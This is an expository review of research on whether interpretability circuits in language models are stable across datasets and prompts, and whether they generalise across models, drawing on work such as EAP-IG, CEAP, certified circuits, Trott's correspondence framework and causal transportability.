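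They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun). To imitate collecting new data, they built 100 datasets by randomly drawing prompts from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit on each. The average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. This order is surprising, since new prompts should cause at least as much variation as resampled old ones. However, the averages are not strictly comparable, because subject-verb agreement had no paraphrasing test.

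Many of these circuits match the full model poorly. The ones from reshuffled data disagreed with it on 44% of prompts on average. Seven settings of the method for IOI on the instruction-tuned Llama produced circuits with 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Two of them had one edge in common. Differences between circuits this poor may not reveal much about how the model works.

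The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 reshuffled datasets exceeds 0.8. It warns that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally good, since some of the variation may come from limited data or approximation error.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the noise to the way EAP-IG calculates scores. Because EAP-IG averages the gradient over the steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original, every step gets equal weight, even one in which the edge's value barely changed. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change that occurred in that step:

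EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP: g_0 × (a_1 − a_0) + g_1 × (a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1} × (a_K − a_{K−1})

Here a_k is the edge's value after k of the K steps, and g_k is the gradient at that point. In an invented example with two steps, edge A's value rises from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with gradients of 1 and 3. If the gradient is constant within each step, the edge changes the output by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, which is the CEAP score. The EAP-IG score is 1 × (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Edge B's value rises evenly from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 1.5 throughout, so both methods give it 1.5. B changes the output more than A, but EAP-IG ranks A first.

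Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scores always rank edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG's scores can rank them wrongly. The theorem does not cover a whole transformer, where later components also process what earlier ones produce, and it does not show that circuits will be stable. The evidence for stability comes from experiments on three tasks in four models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B. For each task, Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful.

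*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee of stability. Its procedure, which works with any circuit-finding method, runs that method on many random subsamples of the prompts, dropping each prompt with probability p. It certifies a component (or edge) as in the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if the method omits it in more than a share τ of them. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

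To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose someone edits r of the prompts. A random subsample drops all r of them with probability p^r, and then the edit makes no difference. So the edit can change how often the method selects a component by at most 1 − p^r. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, which gives

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

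For example, with τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5 and each run uses about a tenth of the prompts. The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level because the selection rates are estimates. On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

This guarantee covers a few edits to the dataset, not a switch to a new kind of prompt. It also doesn't show whether a circuit is the only one. If two circuits work equally well and the method alternates between them, the procedure will abstain wherever they differ. If the method always finds the same one, the procedure will certify that one without detecting the other.

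### Different kinds of prompt

Early evidence that one circuit may not fit every prompt came from stress tests of published circuits. One of the worst inputs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the docstring circuit is a prompt where the correct parameter name is "node". The full model scores "node" above "file", but the circuit scores "file" higher. "File" comes from a different function, whose values they had patched in. The greater-than circuit held up better. On one of its worst inputs, which begins "The dispute lasted from the year 1694", its top prediction is still 95, the same as the full model's.

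In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat the correct name as well as the wrong one, so the circuit's supposed algorithm cannot solve them. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on the same kind of prompt. Nainani and colleagues added "Mary was happy" to the story, and then another sentence about Mary. The table shows the average logit differences.

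| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperforms the full model on the altered prompts because the researchers test it with mean ablation, which removes every path from the input to the heads that detect repetition except the one that begins at the second "John". Those heads therefore never receive the information that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with extra edges from the added words. The edge overlap with the original circuit was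 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second.

The same head can also use different information to do the same job. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, using a single run of the model and no counterfactual. Whenever a head attends to a token, the method splits the head's input into signals, each of which is one earlier component's contribution along one direction that the head reads. It then finds a small set of signals whose removal would make the head stop attending to that token, and applies the same tracing to the components that sent them.

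They applied this to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters by name order, with no visible effect of wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters by wording. One of GPT-2's three name mover heads received very different signals in the two clusters. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, that signal was no use, and the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fitted better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

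Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways.

These clusters come from comparing structure. A stronger test is whether a circuit from one kind of prompt works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on variants of four tasks in three models. They counted a transfer as failed when the circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither.

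One task lists several objects and the box each is in, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction (four of IOI variants and three of box-task variants) are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs. Overlap alone would have been a poor guide to transfer, since the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

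A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in one dataset and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Each row of the table gives one circuit's faithfulness on each task.

| Prompts used for the search | Addition | Box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

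A researcher could not tell from the last row that the prompts involve two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this grouping separated the two variants, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random splits produced some such boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

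### Backup components

Even with many prompts of a single kind, a search may find any of several circuits, because transformers contain redundant parts. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-known example. Tom McGrath and colleagues also found in 2023 that when they ablated an important attention head or layer, another one compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

Redundancy makes the result of a search depend on small details. Suppose that two edges carry the same signal and either is enough. ACDC tests the first edge and deletes it because removing it barely changes the output. The second edge is now indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the other order, it would have kept the first edge instead. Both circuits would be faithful. A slight change in the prompts could also change which edge ACDC keeps.

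Backup heads are not quite the same as two circuits running side by side, since a backup may do little until something else fails.

### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided the uncertainty of searching for circuits by using networks small enough to check every one. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

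One study of a tiny network ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. On average, there were about 536 ways to label every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fits its activity, which makes 45,543 explanations for the network.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if swapping those neurons' values between inputs always produced the output that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the evidence did not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

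When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, although the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four gates. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

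These counts overstate the variety, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. A language model also has to perform far more tasks than an XOR network, which may leave it less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not appear in large language models, but say that anyone who thinks so needs to show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still did not narrow the candidates to one.

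### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2. They found one circuit with a learned mask, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each ranks the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46.

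Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally supports the task through many mechanisms at once, and they distinguish this from a backup that switches on after damage. Their own figures make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would achieve, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit, which works when everything else is switched off, did not take over when the first was missing.

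A search this flexible may assemble circuits that the intact model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues found an IOI circuit with only three edges, and found good alternatives after excluding any one of them. Three edges cannot contain the chain of head groups that Wang and colleagues described, so this test seems easier to pass than one would expect of a test for circuits. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help show how easy the test is to pass.

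### Seventy-five copying circuits

Makou and colleagues addressed this question by varying how common the words in their prompts were, which should not matter because the rule stays the same. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the model's training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixes all four. They then ran ACDC on three independent sets of prompts per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

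The circuits show signs of specialisation, but in the largest model most of the variation between them appears even when the kind of prompt stays the same. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words have more edges than those for common words. By a strict count, the share of edges common to all five conditions falls from 65% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest. Circuits from the same band also overlap more than circuits from different bands in every model, but only slightly. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

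The circuits also work on each other's prompts. In the largest model, they get 88% of prompts right on their own band and average 86% in the other conditions. Rare-word circuits transfer better, scoring 92% on common words, while common-word circuits score 72% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

Another test started with the edges common to all conditions, added further edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy. Accuracy in the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on that band. The added edges probably include some that several bands share, although the paper describes them as unique to one band. The gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and a full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. If the added edges do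 include shared ones, this result is less striking than the direct transfer scores.

Edges that recur across the circuits account for nearly all of their performance. Those that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five is too strict, because in the largest model those edges recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If the model has two routes for the same signal and ACDC keeps one of them each time, neither route will appear in every circuit. By contrast, about 90% of the edges unique to one band appear in only one of the three repeats.

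Makou and colleagues also swapped the model's internal state at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output then followed the prompt that the state came from at least 94% of the time. Swaps between prompts from the same band gave almost the same result.

Earlier studies could easily have missed all this because most of them score circuits by node, which can make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. If a circuit contains one edge from a head, node-level scoring keeps every connection from that head, including those the search rejected, while edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges. For the edges common to all conditions, switching from edge-level to node-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to 97%.

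To check that the tests could detect circuits that really are different, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers as a positive control. The task had two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which one applied. Under one rule, the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and recalls an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, and ablating MLP blocks there damaged only the recall, so the two rules depended on different components.

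The researchers then ran the same analysis on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The analysis can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, again differed in structure but transferred well between bands. In this set, the rare-word circuits were not larger than the others and did not consistently transfer better. On the copying task, EAP-IG picked largely different edges from ACDC, and its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own bands.

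Makou and colleagues state several limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, with three repeats per condition, and they recommend at least five for models above a billion parameters. ACDC keeps or drops an edge at all token positions together, so the study would not distinguish circuits that use the same edge at different positions. It would also miss differences in the information a component carries, such as those Franco and colleagues report for the name mover head. The choice of ablation also matters. Replacing values with zeros removed the small remaining advantage on a circuit's own band, but it also reduced most of the models to near-chance accuracy, leaving little to measure.

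They claim direct support for two of the possible explanations, that the searches are noisy and that several circuits work equally well. They do not claim that the model runs several independent pathways, and their ablation results count against fully independent ones. Removing any one of the 75 circuits brought accuracy to zero or very close to it, but a complete spare pathway for copying should have preserved some of the behaviour.

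### What overlap can show

Low overlap between two circuits does not show that they are different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits from two searches on the same kind of prompt have an average Jaccard index of 0.385, so the same index between two kinds of prompt, or two stages of training, is no evidence that the mechanisms differ. Sheng and Fu's comparison of tie-breaking rules gave a separate reason to distrust overlap, but this problem remains even when the measurement is sound. Circuits that fail on each other's prompts, like the seven pairs that Rai and colleagues found, are better evidence of different mechanisms.

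High overlap does not prove a shared mechanism either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but much less consistent.

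"The IOI circuit" may therefore name a class of interchangeable subgraphs, of which Wang and colleagues published one. Their experiments still show that the heads they list affect the answer and are enough to produce most of it. They do not show that the model needs each of these heads, or that other heads play no part.

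## What would justify extending a finding to other models?

Wang and colleagues found three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name mover heads, that copy the correct name to the output. Concluding that language models in general solve IOI with name mover heads takes several inferences, each of which could fail on its own.

The experiments show that changing certain heads changes the answers to certain prompts. To conclude that GPT-2 small solves the task through these heads, a researcher has to assume that the prompts represent the task fairly and that no other explanation fits the results equally well. No other model contains these particular heads, so the researcher has to describe them in general terms, such as "late heads that copy the name that appears once", and assume that the description captures what matters about them. To extend the result to "models of this kind", the researcher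 has to assume that such a kind exists and that GPT-2 small is typical of it. Applying the result to a model nobody has examined also requires assuming that the model belongs to that kind.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could make circuits in two models "the same". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask what the original experiments support.

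### Individuals and general laws

Trott, a cognitive scientist, borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A list of name mover heads may be enough if the aim is only to describe GPT-2 small, but it is just one observation from a population of models if the aim is a general law.

Trott calls the individuals in this population model instances. An instance is one architecture trained from one set of initial parameters on one dataset, so retraining the architecture from a different random seed produces a new instance. Nobody has worked out what a representative sample of instances would look like. Developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, so even a study of every existing model would not fairly sample the models that could exist. Psychologists have a similar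 problem because they have relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, but they know which population they are trying to describe.

Size, depth, training data and initial parameters all affect how a model behaves, and any of them might help predict which models share a circuit. Trott also mentions the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent things in increasingly similar ways. If that is right, these models may also converge on similar mechanisms.

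A head's number within its layer cannot generalise to other models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), Trott gives the example of a researcher who reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link nouns to their adjectives. There is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this if the model is retrained from another seed. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer would change only their numbers. Layer numbers do mean something, because each layer's input includes the outputs of earlier layers.

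### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Neuroscientists also study individuals that differ in detail, and they compare brain cells by function, connections, gene expression and timing. Trott proposes five ways to compare circuits. The table applies them to induction heads, as Trott does, and to name mover heads, which he does not discuss.

| Correspondence | What has to match | Induction heads | Name mover heads |
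|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the components do | Present in models of many sizes | Clear in GPT-2 small, uncertain in GPT-2 medium |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Similar across models | Similar across Pythia models of different sizes |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | Similar relative depth | Late in GPT-2 small |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | Paired with previous token heads by definition | Steered by S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small |
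| Configurational | Their region of weight space or activation space | Not investigated, as far as Trott knows | No established comparison |

"The same circuit" has a fairly clear meaning for induction heads. The definition refers only to tokens and their order, so researchers can apply it to any language model without first choosing a task. Trott also points out that continuing a repeated sequence is an obvious way to get better at predicting text, which is a reason to expect very different models to learn it. The definition is less clear for some induction heads that seem to respond to repeated types of token as well as exact repetitions, and researchers disagree about how much these heads contribute to learning from examples in a prompt.

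Name mover heads are harder to match, even by function. Trott suggests that two circuits correspond functionally if, for instance, knocking out each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. But knocking out GPT-2 small's name movers changes little because backup heads take over. A model with no name movers could give nearly the same result. A better definition would combine Wang and colleagues' other tests and require a head to attend to the correct name, copy whatever it attends to and affect the output directly. GPT-2 medium has heads that drive the output without attending to the two names. These could count as a variant of the same mechanism or as a different one, depending on how strictly one defines it.

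The relational comparison is also difficult when a head in another model copies the correct name but relies on signals from something other than S-inhibition heads. Such a head would match GPT-2's name movers in function but not in its connections. Something similar happens even within GPT-2 small, where Franco and colleagues found that one name mover receives very different signals depending on which name comes first.

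The timing of a head's emergence during training gives clearer support for a match, at least within one model family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that in Pythia models of different sizes, the ability to do IOI and the heads behind it, including name movers, emerge after similar amounts of training text. A head's position in a late layer is weaker evidence, because a head that reads from S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 has to come after them. Models of different widths have weight matrices of different shapes, so researchers would need a way to align them before they could say that two heads occupy the same region.

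Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two models share a mechanism without describing it. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all such models, so they make altered copies of each model by intervening on components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They check whether the internal states of one copy of model A are more similar to those of another copy of A or of a copy of model B. The score is close to 0 if copies of the same model are nearly always more similar to each other, and 1 if both outcomes are equally likely.

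To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. On IOI, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

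Sun and Toneva infer that interpreting Pythia-160M on this task is enough to interpret Pythia-2.8B, a model about 17 times larger. That would save a lot of work, though the test still requires identifying which components lie outside the circuit in each model. The Pythia models also share their training text and general design, which could make their internal states similar even if their algorithms differed.

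### Does the field need general laws?

One objection Trott considers to this approach is that some researchers may only want to understand one model. He agrees that they needn't worry about generalisation, but he thinks the field as a whole wants general laws. He cites the 2020 article by Olah and colleagues that set out the Circuits programme. They noted that if circuits recur across models, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them. Otherwise, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing so often.

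Trott argues that even if software could search each new model directly, which might make extrapolation unnecessary, researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the circuits resemble each other. He adds that predicting those resemblances would itself be a sign of progress. Current methods are also unstable, so comparing edge lists from two models will not show whether the models work alike, which strengthens his argument.

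Another objection is that function alone settles whether two circuits are the same. Trott accepts that a shared function is probably the only necessary condition. He still values the other comparisons because agreement on several of them makes a match more convincing, and because differences can be informative too. For example, if two circuits do the same job but appear at different times in training, the models' sizes or data may explain the difference.

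Trott also acknowledges that most developers do not release multiple random seeds or intermediate training checkpoints. But he notes that the Pythia and OLMo 2 families allow some of these comparisons, and that comparing positions does not require checkpoints. He tried his scheme in small Pythia models, on heads that attend to the previous token. He anticipates the objection that this case is easy, but he chose it because if researchers cannot generalise about such simple heads in closely related models, they have little hope of doing so with anything harder.

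### Which claims does the evidence support?

A finding may also fail to extend because the original study never established it. Joshi and colleagues analyse this problem with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts claims into three levels. The lowest is association (A and B occur together), followed by intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (in one particular case, B would have been different if A had been). Evidence for a claim at one level does not support claims at a higher level.

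Their main example is refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do some activations predict refusal? | An outside classifier can detect refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does replacing these activations change the rate of refusal? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the result holds for new jailbreaks |
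| Counterfactual | On one prompt that bypassed the safeguards, which change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have worked in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

The last row shows that a claim at the top of the ladder need not be general, because a counterfactual result about one run may apply only to that run.

Most circuit studies provide interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of patching head 9.6, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, in the IOI task. If the answer changes, this supports the claim that intervening on the head affects the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the head is *the* IOI mechanism, or that the result holds for every IOI-like prompt.

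They want researchers to state the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, which statisticians call the estimand. "The importance of head 9.6" is too vague. A suitable estimand would be the average change in logit difference, over a stated set of prompts, when the head takes its value from a prompt with the names swapped.

Researchers should also describe the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Suppose the correct name always comes first in a set of IOI prompts. "Copy the name that appears once" and "copy the first name" then predict the same answers, so both belong to the equivalence class until someone tests prompts with the names reversed, where the two rules give opposite answers. The effect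 of ablating a head on the original prompts is still identifiable, because both explanations have to agree with the measurement, but the rule the model follows is not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this ambiguity as a general cause of poor generalisation.

Joshi and colleagues are stricter about counterfactual claims. They argue that patching alone cannot support them, because a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. This requirement seems too demanding for claims about a single activation. A transformer's weights and input are fully known, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe what the model would have done. The requirement makes more sense for claims about a concept such as honesty, where it is unclear what it would mean to change only that concept. Joshi and colleagues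 leave it to future research to determine when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 published papers, and found that 53.5% of the claims they could score used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. A typical example is a paper that presents an activation patching result as "the circuit". Excluding cases that rest only on conventional phrasing lowers the figure to 47%.

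These percentages are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial classification under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated it from a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper is also inconsistent about the common verb "encodes", which counts as counterfactual language in the instructions for classifying claims but appears in the checklist for authors as an example of an associational claim ("X encodes Y"). Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures the risk of misreading, not whether the findings are wrong.

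Lin and Liu (2026) found a related omission. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, and a larger check of 30 papers by two human coders found a similar pattern. Instead, the papers often used scores such as faithfulness to support their causal claims, although rival circuits may score just as well.

### Carrying a causal result over

Joshi and colleagues draw on the theory of transportability for the conditions under which a causal result holds elsewhere. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", meaning that they list reasons a result might not carry over but rarely say what would have to be true for it to do so.

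In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment for each age group, and someone wants to predict the result in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks probabilities in New York. Suppose 20% of younger patients and 40% of older patients recover when treated. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are in the younger group, the overall recovery rate there is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 26%. If 40% of people in New York are in the younger group, the predicted rate there is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 32%.

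The formula can fail if z is only a proxy. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a study that records language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it varies with age. The original result needs no adjustment if New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles and just learn languages earlier, but it does need adjustment if they are older. The recorded data may look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to know why language skill differs between the cities.

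Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a selection diagram. This is a causal graph shared by both populations, with an extra arrow pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Variables without an extra arrow are assumed to have the same mechanism in both. If every variable has an extra arrow, experiments on the first population provide no information about the second.

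For circuits, the theory treats new prompts very differently from new models. When researchers try new prompts on GPT-2 small, its weights stay the same, so each component still computes the same function of its inputs. If they have measured a head's effect separately for each name order, they can reweight those measurements for a new mix of prompts, as long as name order isn't a proxy for something else that matters. In a newly trained model, all the weights may be different, so every component gets an extra arrow. The two models may not even share a causal graph, since no component of the new model is automatically the counterpart of head 9.6. Researchers therefore need independent reasons to think that some of the mechanisms are the same before they extend a result to the new model.

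Joshi and colleagues do not attempt such a transfer. They suggest testing whether transportability conditions can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. They acknowledge that interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted these tools.

### What the two accounts leave open

Trott asks which models resemble each other, and Joshi and colleagues ask which claim the evidence supports. A study can answer one question well and the other poorly. A careful experiment on head 9.6 may support a precise causal claim about GPT-2 small without giving any reason to expect a similar head in other models. Conversely, Trott's experiment follows an attention pattern across many models but does not test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

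The two accounts could work together, since Trott's comparisons could supply some of the reasons transportability requires for believing that two models share a mechanism. Researchers can observe attention patterns, depth and time of appearance without intervening on the model. If these features reliably accompanied a particular function in the models already tested, their presence in a new model would be evidence that it has the function too. But Trott does not say how much weight each comparison deserves, or how many models must match before a claim extends to another. He hopes for a classification of models, like a family tree, that predicts which ones share mechanisms.

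Joshi and colleagues do not say which models share mechanisms, and the interventions they rely on have weaknesses. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that testing what would change without a component can miss causes when several components are each sufficient, as the name movers and their backups nearly are. Causal effects in networks also do not always chain together, so head A may affect head B, and head B may affect the output, without A affecting the output. A circuit assembled from separate tests of each connection could therefore include routes that do not affect the output.

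Prediction alone may not require causal evidence. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) looks for correlations across populations of models, as observational studies do in other sciences, and uses them to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs. An internal pattern can indicate which algorithm a model follows even if the model does not use the pattern to run that algorithm. But such a correlation helps predict a new model's behavior only if that model resembles the ones already studied, and researchers do not yet know which resemblances matter.

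## Which circuit findings have recurred across models and tasks?

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence came from image classifiers. Networks with four different architectures all had units that detect curves and units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse detail. Similar units also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects. Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but could not tell whether simple visual features were typical or exceptional in recurring.

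They also said that better evidence would require researchers to establish what several features do, find those features in many models, and show that the weights between them have the same structure. Correlation alone is not enough, because units in two networks can be highly correlated while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs. Most studies of language models have provided weaker evidence, usually that a component in each model passes the same test.

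### Small networks with a known task

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the hypothesis on networks small enough to analyse completely. The networks learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One example is addition on a clock face, where 7 + 8 = 3. Another is shuffling five cards, where one shuffle followed by another always gives the same result as some single shuffle.

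Mathematicians can write the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. Such a set of matrices is called a representation, and a group usually has several. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network turns its inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. For a clock with n hours, the matrices are rotations and the score for each answer is

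score(c) = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

where k identifies the representation. With n = 12, k = 1, a = 7 and b = 8, the correct answer, 3, scores 2. Its neighbour 4 scores 1.73, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −2.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination, and found signs of this algorithm in every network. But the representations varied between networks. Of 50 networks that learned the five-card shuffles from different seeds, most used two representations and some used more, and they didn't all use the same ones. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that *weak* universality holds, meaning that the networks draw on one family of solutions, but that *strong* universality fails, because the particular circuits differ. If so, studying one network can show what kinds of solution to expect in others without predicting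 which one each will learn.

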